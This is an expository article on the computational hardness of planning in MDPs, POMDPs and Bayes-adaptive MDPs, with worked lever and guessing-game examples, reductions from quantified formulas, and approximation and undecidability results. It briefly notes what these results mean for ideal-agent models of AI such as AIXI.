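# The computational hardness of Bayes-adaptive planning and its consequences for ideal-agent models of AI

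## Planning in an unknown environment: definitions and an example

Bayes-adaptive planning is the problem of choosing actions well in an environment whose rules the agent does not fully know. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, starts with a prior, which is a list of ways the environment might work and a probability for each. Every action brings some reward and may also bring evidence about which item on the list is true. A plan is Bayes-optimal if no other plan has a higher expected total reward under the prior, where the total includes whatever the agent gains later from what it learns now. Finding a Bayes-optimal plan is very hard in general, and computer scientists have proved theorems about how hard it is.

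The question matters because much of the theory of advanced AI relies on ideal-agent models, which predict or evaluate an AI system by working out what a perfectly rational agent would do in its place. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers every computable environment. Some researchers use ideal-agent models to argue that capable systems would seek power, and others use them to design systems that would stay safe. If no buildable machine can compute the ideal behaviour, or even come close to it, each argument needs to be checked to see whether it requires an exactly optimal agent or only one that is good at getting what it wants.

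### Three models of choice over time

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice by an agent that sees the current state and knows the transition probabilities and rewards. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and an expected reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) give the example of an online shop in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the customer's features and the contents of the cart, the action is a product suggestion, and the reward is the profit at checkout. If the shop knows how likely each customer is to respond in each way to a suggestion, choosing what to suggest is an MDP.

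A policy is a rule for picking actions. The best policy in an MDP follows from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the most that an agent can expect to earn from there on:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Each state has one unknown, $V(s)$. Planning in an MDP is easy in the sense that standard methods find all these unknowns in a time that grows moderately with the number of states and actions.

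A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly, so that it must act on observations. The shop faces one if it cannot see how willing a customer is to spend and can only guess from the clicks. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965. Since the agent does not know the state, it keeps a belief state $b$, its current probability distribution over what it cannot see. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

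$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

Here $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ if action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The sum moves the old belief forward one step, the factor in front gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief state contains all the information in the history that is relevant to future reward, so an agent that keeps track of its belief doesn't need to store the history.

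A Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) is the planning problem of an agent that sees the state but has only a prior over which MDP it is in. The same shop faces one if it sees all it needs to know about the customer but does not know how customers respond to suggestions. Each candidate MDP with positive prior probability is a hypothesis. Write $P_i$ and $r_i$ for the transition probabilities and rewards under hypothesis $i$, and $b(i)$ for its current probability. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in $s'$, Bayes' rule becomes

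$$b'(i)=\frac{b(i)\,P_i(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_j b(j)\,P_j(s'\mid s,a)}$$

Suppose the shop thinks it equally likely that 30 per cent or 10 per cent of customers buy a product on seeing it. One sale raises the probability of the 30 per cent hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the next customer does not buy, this probability falls to 0.7.

The agent can now treat the pair of state and belief as if it were the state of a larger MDP, and the Bellman equation carries over:

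$$V(s,b)=\max_a\sum_i b(i)\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

The policy that picks a maximising action at every pair is the Bayes-optimal policy. The equation differs from the ordinary one in the $b'$ on the right. If an action earns little now but leads to a more informative belief, $V(s',b')$ is higher because the agent will choose better from there. The recursion therefore balances exploration (trying things in order to learn) and exploitation (using what one already knows) without a bonus for curiosity. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count this among the main attractions of the Bayesian approach, but they also note that planning over beliefs usually takes more computation than planning over states.

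A BAMDP is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state, the identity of the true hypothesis, never changes. Any method that solves all POMDPs therefore also solves BAMDPs. But a method that solves BAMDPs may not work for other POMDPs, so a proof that POMDPs are hard does not by itself show that BAMDPs are hard.

### The lever example

A machine has two levers. Each day, the agent can either pull one lever or inspect the machine. The safe lever gives a reward of 1. The new lever is either good, in which case each pull gives a reward of 2, or bad, in which case the first pull gives nothing and permanently breaks the machine. The agent assigns a probability of one half to each possibility. Inspecting the machine gives no reward, but it turns on a green light if the new lever is good and a red light if it is bad. The discount factor is 0.9, which can be read as a 10 per cent chance each day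 that the process ends for unrelated reasons.

An income of 1 a day forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and 2 a day is worth 20. Pulling the safe lever forever is therefore worth 10. Pulling the new lever forever is worth 20 or 0 with equal probability, so it is also worth 10 on average. An agent that inspects first earns nothing today, and from tomorrow it has an income worth 20 or 10, depending on the light. The average is 15, which the one-day delay reduces to 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. An agent that knew the truth from the start could expect the full 15 because it would not have to wait.

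| Policy | Total if the new lever is good | Total if it is bad | Expected total | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lever for ever | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| New lever from the first day | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Inspect, then pull the better lever | 18 | 9 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Know the truth from the start | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

Regret, in the last column, is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true environment from the start. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define it for bandits, problems with no changing state in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. They take the difference between what the best machine would have paid and what the chosen machine paid in each round, then add up these differences. Even the Bayes-optimal policy usually has some regret, because it has to give up some reward to learn about the environment.

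To confirm that inspecting at once is Bayes-optimal, let $p$ be the probability that the new lever is good and write out the recursion for the machine before any light is on:

$$V(p)=\max\{\,1+0.9\,V(p),\;\;20p,\;\;0.9\,[20p+10(1-p)]\,\}$$

The three terms are the values of the safe lever, the new lever and inspection, in that order. At $p=\tfrac12$, the new lever gives 10 and inspection gives 13.5. Pulling the safe lever today and inspecting tomorrow gives 1 + 0.9 × 13.5 = 13.15, so it is better to inspect today. Inspection is best whenever $p$ lies between 1/9 and 9/11. Below that range, the new lever is too unlikely to be good to justify losing a day's reward, and above it, the agent does better to pull the new lever without inspecting. With even odds and a discount factor under 2/3, inspection is no longer worthwhile because the reward lost that day exceeds the expected gain from seeing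 the light.

An agent that knew the new lever was good would pull it, and one that knew it was bad would pull the safe lever, so neither would have a reason to inspect. An agent that planned for one hypothesis at a time would therefore never inspect. This includes agents that use posterior sampling, which draws a hypothesis from current beliefs and acts optimally as if it were true. To recognize the value of inspecting, an agent must take its own future beliefs into account when planning, and this is the part of the calculation that becomes computationally demanding in larger problems.

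The new lever, if bad, is a trap, meaning an action whose long-term damage no later action can undo. Without the option to inspect, the agent can find out whether the lever is bad only by pulling it. No policy is then worth more than 10, and the expected regret is at least 5. Greater patience does not help. With a discount factor of 0.99, an informed agent expects 150, while an uninformed agent that cannot inspect expects only 100. If the uninformed agent can inspect, it expects 148.5, and its regret stays at 1.5 however patient it is.

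### Why beliefs multiply

The lever problem is easy because the agent can hold only three beliefs while the machine works: one half, certainly good and certainly bad. Larger problems can have many more. Consider an agent with two actions, each followed by one of two observations. After one step it may have had any of 4 histories, after two steps 16, and after $h$ steps $4^h$. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 44 days ahead make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so it is reasonable to plan 44 days ahead. Over 44 days there are $4^{44}$ possible histories, or about $3\times10^{26}$. In a POMDP each of them can lead to a different belief, because the hidden state may change between observations, which makes their order matter.

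In a BAMDP many histories lead to the same belief. The true hypothesis does not change, so the posterior depends only on how many times each transition has occurred. In the shop, a sale followed by a refusal leaves the probability at 0.7, and so does a refusal followed by a sale. For an environment of fixed size, the number of reachable beliefs therefore grows only as a power of the horizon, but the exponent is the number of possible transitions, which can be as high as $|S|^2|A|$ and soon becomes enormous. When the environment grows along with the horizon, as it does in most problems of interest, the growth is exponential again. Suppose a machine has twenty new levers, each independently good or bad, and each needs its own inspection. Inspecting them all takes twenty days, and the lights can end up in any of $2^{20}$ patterns, about a million. Along the way, each lever may be known to be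 good, known to be bad, or not yet inspected, so the agent may pass through any of $3^{20}$ beliefs, about 3.5 billion.

Large numbers like these do not prove that planning is hard. Twenty names can be ordered in more than $10^{18}$ ways, but a laptop can alphabetize them instantly because it does not have to try every order. A planning algorithm might likewise avoid visiting every belief. Showing that no such shortcut exists requires an argument from complexity theory rather than a count.

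### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input. It mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, so "find the best policy" becomes "is there a policy worth at least 13?" Planning in an MDP is in the class P, which contains the questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length.

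NP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof might take far longer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can verify a proposed group, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying all the groups.

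A reduction is a fast translation that turns every instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y would also give a fast algorithm for X. To show that planning is hard, one has to translate some notoriously hard problem into planning, not planning into the hard problem. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The search for 300 friends is NP-complete in its general form. So are satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to make it true, and, as Fortnow notes, tens of thousands of others. Because every NP-complete problem reduces to every other, either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

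PP is the class of majority questions, such as whether more than half of the possible assignments to a formula's variables make it true. Finding one satisfying assignment, which would be enough to answer the corresponding NP question, helps little here because the answer depends on how many there are. Such questions arise in planning even before the agent starts looking for a good policy, because whether a given plan earns more than some amount on average depends on how many of the possible sequences of chance events turn out well.

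PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$, and so on, that makes a given formula true. This is like a game in which one player tries to make the formula true and the other tries to make it false. Planning is similar, but with chance in place of the opponent. The agent acts, sees what happens, and chooses its next action accordingly. The tree of possibilities is exponentially large, but a computer can evaluate one branch at a time, record its value, and reuse the memory for the next. A problem can therefore need little memory even if, as far as anyone knows, it needs a great deal of time.

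Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop.

P is contained in NP, NP in PP, and PP in PSPACE. Nearly all specialists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. AI systems have settled so many old questions in 2026 that this statement needs a date. On 3 December 2026, the complexity theorist Fortnow still described P versus NP as open and expected no proof in a lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, thought in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that a proof might come within days or take a year or more. Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent.

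That estimate was a response to a proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each published on 23 November. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that no polynomial-size circuit made only of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. The permanent is a sum computed from the entries of a matrix, and it is as hard to compute as the number of solutions to an NP problem. An ordinary computer can do more with its bits than add and multiply, so it remains unknown whether one could count solutions in polynomial time.

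The hardness theorems for planning are therefore conditional. A PSPACE-complete planning problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PSPACE. P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because P = PSPACE would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP and many others. Many other lower bounds in computer science rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. Any claim that planning takes exponential time because of the hypothesis has lost its support, but PSPACE-completeness theorems do not depend on it and still hold.

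The refutation has had no practical effect so far. OpenAI announced its own algorithm against the hypothesis on 26 October, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. Complexity results describe growth as inputs become arbitrarily large, and a difference in growth can appear only at sizes too large to matter in practice.

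Hardness results also describe the worst case. An algorithm counts as solving a problem only if it is right on every instance, so a single family of difficult instances is enough to make a problem hard. The instances that people care about may be much easier. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow pointed out that current tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. He concluded that NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches, whereas students once learned to give up. For example, an agent facing the machine with twenty levers has billions of possible beliefs, but it can stop looking after one green light, because the light shows that it has found a lever as good as any on the machine.

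## How hard it is to plan when the state is hidden

Planning can be very hard for an agent that cannot see the state, even if it knows every rule of its environment. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that planning in a known MDP takes polynomial time, while planning in a known POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. If the agent gets no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete. The horizon in these results is at most polynomial in the length of the problem's description, so the difficulty does not come from planning extremely far ahead.

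The MDP case is easy because the agent can plan backwards. It finds the best action and its value in every state with one step left, uses those values to find the best actions with two steps left, and so on. Each round goes through every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, a laptop can do the billion multiplications in a few seconds at most. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that the problem is complete for P, so parallel processors most likely cannot speed it up much.

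This efficiency is relative to the number of states, which may be enormous. A description with $n$ yes-or-no features, for instance, stands for $2^n$ states. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, argued that MDPs are efficiently solvable in theory but that large ones still lacked fast practical algorithms. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that when states are given by compressed descriptions, such as lists of features, even getting within a fixed amount of the best value is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. That class is provably larger than P, so this result needs no unproved assumption. But the proof uses rewards with exponentially many digits, which few real problems have.

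Turning a POMDP into an MDP over beliefs leads to the same growth. The 1987 reduction resolves whether a cleverer method can avoid this growth.

### Turning a logical formula into a POMDP

The reduction starts from the standard PSPACE-complete problem, in which one player sets some variables of a formula and an opponent sets the others. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and the formula is true if every clause is true. The task is to build a POMDP in which the agent can earn a certain amount exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, restate the construction as follows:

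1. At the start, the environment picks one of the clauses at random and does not show it to the agent.
2. The variables then come up in order. The agent sets the first player's variables, and a fair coin sets the opponent's. The agent sees every value.
3. As soon as some value makes the hidden clause true, the process moves to a safe state and the agent loses nothing.
4. If the last variable has its value and the hidden clause is still false, the agent gets a reward of −1. All other rewards are 0.

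The POMDP has three states for each clause-variable pair (one where the variable awaits its value, one for "true" and one for "false"), plus two final states. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a POMDP with 120,002 states, which a computer can write down quickly even though the variables have $2^{100}$ possible assignments.

If the first player has a winning strategy, the agent can copy it and make every clause true however the coins fall, so the expected reward is 0. Conversely, suppose some policy has an expected reward of 0. No reward is positive, so the policy can never lose. Any clause could be the hidden one and any sequence of coin flips could occur, so the agent's choices must make every clause true for every sequence. The agent does not know which clause is hidden, so its choices cannot depend on it, and they amount to a winning strategy for the whole formula. A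 fair coin can replace the opponent because even one losing sequence would make the expected reward negative.

Here is a small case:

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3:\;(x_1\lor x_2)\land(x_2\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_2\lor\lnot x_3)$$

The agent sets $x_1$, the coin sets $x_2$, and the agent sets $x_3$. Setting $x_1$ true satisfies the first clause. The second clause requires at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ to be true, and the third requires at least one to be false, so $x_3$ must be the opposite of $x_2$. An agent that sets $x_1$ true, looks at the coin and then gives $x_3$ the opposite value never loses. Its expected reward is 0, and the formula is true.

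Three clauses and two coin results make six equally likely runs. If the agent always sets $x_3$ true, it loses only when the third clause is hidden and the coin makes $x_2$ true, for an expected reward of −1/6. If it always sets $x_3$ false, it instead loses when the second clause is hidden and $x_2$ is false.

If the order is changed so that the agent has to set $x_3$ before the coin sets $x_2$, the agent can no longer respond to the coin. The best it can do is −1/6, and the reordered formula is false. If the agent could see the clause, it would again lose nothing, because it could set $x_3$ true for the second clause and false for the third. The problem would then be an ordinary MDP, and solving it wouldn't show whether the formula is true. Hiding the clause forces the agent to make one set of choices that works for all clauses at once.

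In a formula with 50 coin flips, the agent's later choices can depend on which of $2^{50}$ sequences of results occurred. A fast planning algorithm would determine whether suitable choices exist without checking every sequence, and so would solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Evaluating the tree of possibilities branch by branch proves the other half of the theorem, that planning is no harder than PSPACE.

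Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even with unlimited computation beforehand, an agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it acts. A policy written as a table has one entry for every history, and in general there is probably no way to compress the table into something an agent can store and consult quickly.

The hidden clause never changes during a run, so this POMDP is close to a problem in which the agent does not know the environment's rules. The next section covers such problems.

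### Planning without a final step

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open how hard planning is when the process goes on forever. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value. Their theorem covers discounted rewards, undiscounted total rewards and average reward per step.

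For average reward, Lusena and colleagues describe a construction that turns any computer program into a POMDP with no observations, where a policy is just an endless list of actions. If the program eventually stops, exactly one list has an average reward close to 1, and all the others have an average close to 0. If the program runs forever, every list has an average close to 0. Even a rough estimate of the best average reward would therefore show whether the program stops. Since that question is undecidable, no algorithm can compute or approximate the best average reward.

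Discounting removes this second obstacle. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, everything after step $h$ adds at most $\gamma^h R/(1-\gamma)$ to the total. An agent that wants to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best value can therefore ignore all steps after

$$h=\frac{\ln\big(R/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

and solve the finite problem that remains. With rewards of up to 2, as in the lever example, and a discount factor of 0.9, 73 steps are enough to come within 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent needs 986.

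In the discounted case, it remains undecidable whether the best policy is worth more than an exact threshold, such as 13. The agent can compute the value over longer and longer horizons, with a shrinking margin of error. If the true value is 13.2 or 12.8, the margin eventually becomes small enough to give an answer. If the true value is exactly 13, the margin always includes 13 and the computation never ends. The theorem implies that no algorithm can recognize all such ties. An agent that would accept a policy within 0.01 of the best one doesn't need to recognize them, so undecidability by itself is a weak objection to discounted planning. The serious obstacle is the time it takes to solve the finite-horizon problem, because the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

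### Settling for a policy that is nearly optimal

The 1987 reduction also depends on an exact threshold. When a formula is false, the agent may lose in only one of the possible combinations of clause and coin flips. With 100 clauses and 50 coin flips, this lowers its expected value by less than $10^{-17}$. A planner that ignored such small losses could achieve close to the optimal value and still give the wrong answer about the formula. Proving that good approximations are hard to find requires POMDPs in which true and false formulas lead to very different values.

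Lusena and colleagues built them. Their guarantee is multiplicative: an algorithm is an $\varepsilon$-approximation if, on every POMDP with non-negative rewards, it reaches at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best value. They ruled out such algorithms for every fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1, so even a promise of 1 per cent of the optimum is too much to ask. What one has to assume depends on what the policy may use:

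| What the policy may use | Horizon | Guarantee ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current observation | Finite, or infinite with discounted or average reward | Any fixed fraction of the best such policy | P ≠ NP |
| Only the current observation | Finite | At least the average value of all such policies | P ≠ NP |
| The current observation and the time | Finite | Any fixed fraction of the best such policy, even with nothing to observe | P ≠ NP |
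| The whole history | Finite | Any fixed fraction of the best value | P ≠ PSPACE |
| The time, or the whole history | Infinite, average reward | Any fixed fraction of the best value | None |

The proof for policies that use only the time works by amplifying a small difference in value. Given a formula with $m$ clauses and no opponent, the environment again hides a random clause. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can always succeed. Otherwise, every assignment leaves at least one clause false, and the agent succeeds with probability at most $1-1/m$. Chaining $m^2$ copies of this process, with a reward of 1 only if the agent gets through all of them, keeps the value at 1 for a satisfiable formula but lowers it to at most $(1-1/m)^{m^2}$ for any other, which is below $e^{-m}$. With 10 clauses and 100 copies, the value for an unsatisfiable formula is less than 0.00003. An algorithm that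 guaranteed 1 per cent of the optimum would therefore tell the two cases apart and solve an NP-complete problem.

The hardness proof for policies that use the whole history needs a stronger tool, because coin flips replace the opponent and an agent may do well against most of them. Lusena and colleagues use a 1992 theorem by Adi Shamir to translate any PSPACE problem into a game against chance that the best player wins either almost always or almost never. The POMDP must then include a check that the agent plays fairly. It secretly tracks only one variable, since recording all $n$ would take $2^n$ states. After the variables have their values, the agent must repeat them as the process goes through the formula clause by clause. If it contradicts the tracked variable, it can earn nothing in any later round. Because the agent doesn't know which variable is tracked, it cannot gain much by cheating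 over enough rounds, and a wide gap in value remains between the two kinds of game.

A guarantee in absolute terms, such as "within 5 units of the best value", is no easier to give than a multiplicative one if rewards can be of any size. If we multiply all rewards by 1,000, run the algorithm and divide its answer by 1,000, the error is at most 0.005 on the original scale. Lusena and colleagues use a large enough factor to turn any absolute guarantee into an arbitrarily fine multiplicative one. This method fails when rewards have a fixed upper limit. Lusena and colleagues mention an earlier positive result for such a case, in which the reward is the probability of reaching a goal and only a few states share each observation.

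Limits on reward size also explain why these theorems are consistent with the cut-off for discounted problems. To extend the hardness proof to discounted problems, Lusena and colleagues enlarge the final reward until it cancels the discount. For a formula with 10 clauses and 10 variables and a discount factor of 0.9, the final reward has to be about $10^{50}$. If the bounds on rewards, the discount factor and the permitted error are all fixed, the agent only has to look a fixed number of steps ahead. The number of histories is then a fixed power of the number of actions and observations, which counts as polynomial even though the power may be 73. The hard cases are therefore those in which the distant future matters, either because the agent is patient or because the rewards are very large.

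These are also worst-case results. Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many instances, and they conclude that testing an approximate planner on examples may be the most appropriate way to judge it.

### Which restrictions make planning easier

Real environments may lack the features that the reductions exploit. Bovy and colleagues drew a map of how the difficulty of finite-horizon planning changes as one restricts what the agent sees or how the environment moves:

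| What the agent sees | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The state at every step | In P |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Partial observations, with all randomness confined to the starting state | NP-complete |
| The state with a fixed probability at each step, and otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
| Partial observations, plus a chance of seeing the state at each step | PSPACE-complete |
| Partial observations | PSPACE-complete |

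The three middle cases are in NP because a good policy has a short description, which a computer can check in polynomial time. A blind agent's policy is a list of actions, one for each step. In a deterministic POMDP, only the starting state is random, so a given policy produces one history per starting state, and there are never more histories to plan for than states. If the agent sees either the exact state or nothing, its belief depends only on the last state it saw and its actions since then. Its policy is then a table indexed by that state, the time the agent saw it and the current time.

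These problems are still NP-complete because encoding a formula with no universal quantifiers requires no randomness, and deciding whether some assignment makes such a formula true is already NP-hard.

More surprisingly, planning remains PSPACE-hard even if the agent sometimes sees the true state. Bovy and colleagues modified the 1987 POMDP so that at every step the agent has a probability of one half of seeing the true state, including the hidden clause. There is still a small probability that the agent never sees the state during a run. Since no reward is positive, a policy with an expected reward of 0 must never lose, even in these runs, and this again requires a winning strategy for the whole formula.

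The argument depends heavily on the exact threshold. In the reordered example, where the agent has to set $x_3$ before the coin sets $x_2$, it gets three chances to see the clause before it must commit. The probability that it misses the clause all three times is 1/8, so its expected loss falls from 1/6 to 1/48. With forty chances, the expected loss would be less than one in a trillion. The theorem shows that it is hard to decide whether the loss is exactly zero. The problem may be much easier for an agent that accepts small losses, which is why some of the positive results on approximation rely on informative observations.

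One can also restrict the policy instead of the environment. Bovy and colleagues show that finding the best policy for an agent with a fixed number of memory states is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed policy of this kind quickly. One bit of memory is enough in the worked example, since the agent only has to remember how the coin fell. In other problems, limited memory may exclude every good policy. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) shows that finding or evaluating a small plan can be complete for P, NP, PP, PSPACE or several classes in between, depending on how compactly the problem is written and whether the plan is a fixed sequence of actions, branches on what happens or contains loops.

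## How hard it is to plan when the environment's rules are unknown

A BAMDP looks easier than other POMDPs because its hidden part never changes. Once an observation rules out a hypothesis, no later observation can bring it back. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, calls this monotonic information gain and gives as one example the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which every answer permanently removes some possible codes. In a general POMDP, by contrast, an agent that has located the hidden state can lose track of it one step later.

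Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) proved in *MOMDPs* that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete, and therefore hard in the worst case, even if the agent knows that the true environment is on a finite list of MDPs.

### From a guessing game to a list of candidate models

Chadès and colleagues wanted to help conservationists manage the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four management actions. Managers could observe the population but did not know which expert was right. Chadès and colleagues call this a hidden-model MDP, a BAMDP whose prior covers a finite list of models. The same structure is common in robotics, where Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016) use it for tasks whose hidden variables are constant or change deterministically.

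The hardness proof starts from a guessing game called State Disambiguation. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) defined the game. One of a finite set of possible states is true, each state has a known probability, and the agent may run a limited number of tests. Each possible test result is consistent with some states and rules out the others. If several results are consistent with the true state, each is equally likely. The agent earns a reward, which may depend on the true state, only if the results leave exactly one possible state. The problem is to decide whether some strategy for choosing tests has an expected reward of at least a given amount.

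Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Using the wrong manoeuvre destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain what the gap is. Its best first test depends on whether it has time for a second. If it has time for only one, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two different tests, it should first drop a small object and listen, then choose the second test based on the result.

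A smaller example shows how much this can matter. Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely, and the agent may run two of these three tests:

- Test A separates hypotheses 1 and 2 from 3 and 4.
- Test B separates hypotheses 1 and 3 from 2 and 4.
- Test C separates hypothesis 1 from the other three.

The reward is 1 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong guess, and 0 for declining to guess. Test C is the only test that can identify the truth by itself, with probability 1/4. If it does not, three hypotheses remain, and one more test can single out only one of them. An agent that begins with C therefore identifies the truth half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5. Tests A and B together always identify the truth, so an agent that plans ahead runs both and gets 1.

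In this example, an agent that always picked the most informative test would have started correctly, because test A gives one bit of information on average and test C gives only 0.81. But no rule for choosing tests can be both fast to compute and right for every list of tests, unless P = PSPACE.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved this by translating a known PSPACE-complete problem into a planning problem. In the known problem, an agent and chance take turns setting the variables of a formula, and the question is whether the agent can make the formula true with probability at least one half. In the planning problem, the environment has one possible state for each clause of the formula, which is worth nothing, and one special state, which is worth 1. For each of its variables, the agent has one test that stands for "true" and another that stands for "false". If the environment is in the special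 state, the test result also sets chance's next variable at random, and it rules out the state for every clause that either variable's value satisfies. The agent can be sure of the special state only after ruling out all the clause states, which means that the chosen values make the formula true.

The agent must also set its variables in the right order, so Conitzer and Sandholm add more possible truths with very large rewards. The agent can be certain of finding them only by running the tests for each variable on schedule. A formula with 400 clauses and 100 variables, 50 of them set by chance, becomes a game with 1,676 possible truths.

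Chadès and colleagues turn State Disambiguation into a BAMDP by making each possible truth a hypothesis, each test an action, and each test result an observed state. After the last test, the agent names a hypothesis. As printed, the reduction penalises every final action except the correct guess, so an agent that is still unsure loses reward, whereas it would score 0 in State Disambiguation. The two problems can therefore have different values. Adding a final action worth 0 and making the penalty for wrong guesses large enough fixes this. The penalty needs only polynomially many digits, so the theorem still holds.

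The special structure still saves time in practice. In one version of the finch problem, with 81 visible states and two models, a standard exact method took 704 seconds to plan four steps ahead, while a method that used the fact that the population is visible took 0.59 seconds. With two visible states and four models, the improvement was much smaller, from 349 to 107 seconds for five steps.

### Reliable tests and deterministic hypotheses

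The actions in the guessing game only gather information. In *Purely Epistemic Markov Decision Processes*, Sabbadin, Lang and Ravoanjanahary studied problems of this kind, such as medical diagnosis and database queries. They showed that planning is PSPACE-complete even if no action can change the world, so choosing what to find out is as hard as planning in a general POMDP.

The problem becomes easier if tests are reliable, meaning that the truth determines each result. Sabbadin and colleagues give an example with six possible truths. One test separates 1 and 6 from each other and from the rest, a second separates odd from even, and a third separates 1, 2 and 3 from 4, 5 and 6. If the first test leaves 2, 3, 4 and 5, the second reduces these to a pair, and the third distinguishes between the two. At every stage, the results divide the truths into groups that do not overlap, so there are never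 more groups than truths. Repeating a reliable test gives no new information, so a plan never needs more steps than there are tests. A complete plan is therefore short enough to check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

Planning is NP-hard when the environment's rules are unknown. Suppose the agent can earn a reward only if one particular hypothesis about the rules is true, and each test can rule out certain other hypotheses. To confirm that hypothesis, the agent needs tests that together rule out all the others. Deciding whether a given number of tests is enough is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

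Sabbadin and colleagues also state that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. They argue for this in a single sentence in a footnote, and their construction does not support the claim if value means total reward. In that construction, an agent that always picks the test covering the most remaining truths gets at least roughly half of the best total.

The argument for membership in NP extends to agents that change the world as they learn about it, as long as every hypothesis is deterministic. After each action, the hypotheses not yet ruled out either agree on the next state or split into groups. A list of $N$ hypotheses can split at most $N-1$ times, so at most $2N-1$ groups can arise under any one policy. The agent needs one instruction for each pair of group and state, which is at most $(2N-1)|S|$ instructions. With 100 hypotheses and 1,000 states, the limit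 is 199,000. A computer can simulate these instructions under each hypothesis and average the results.

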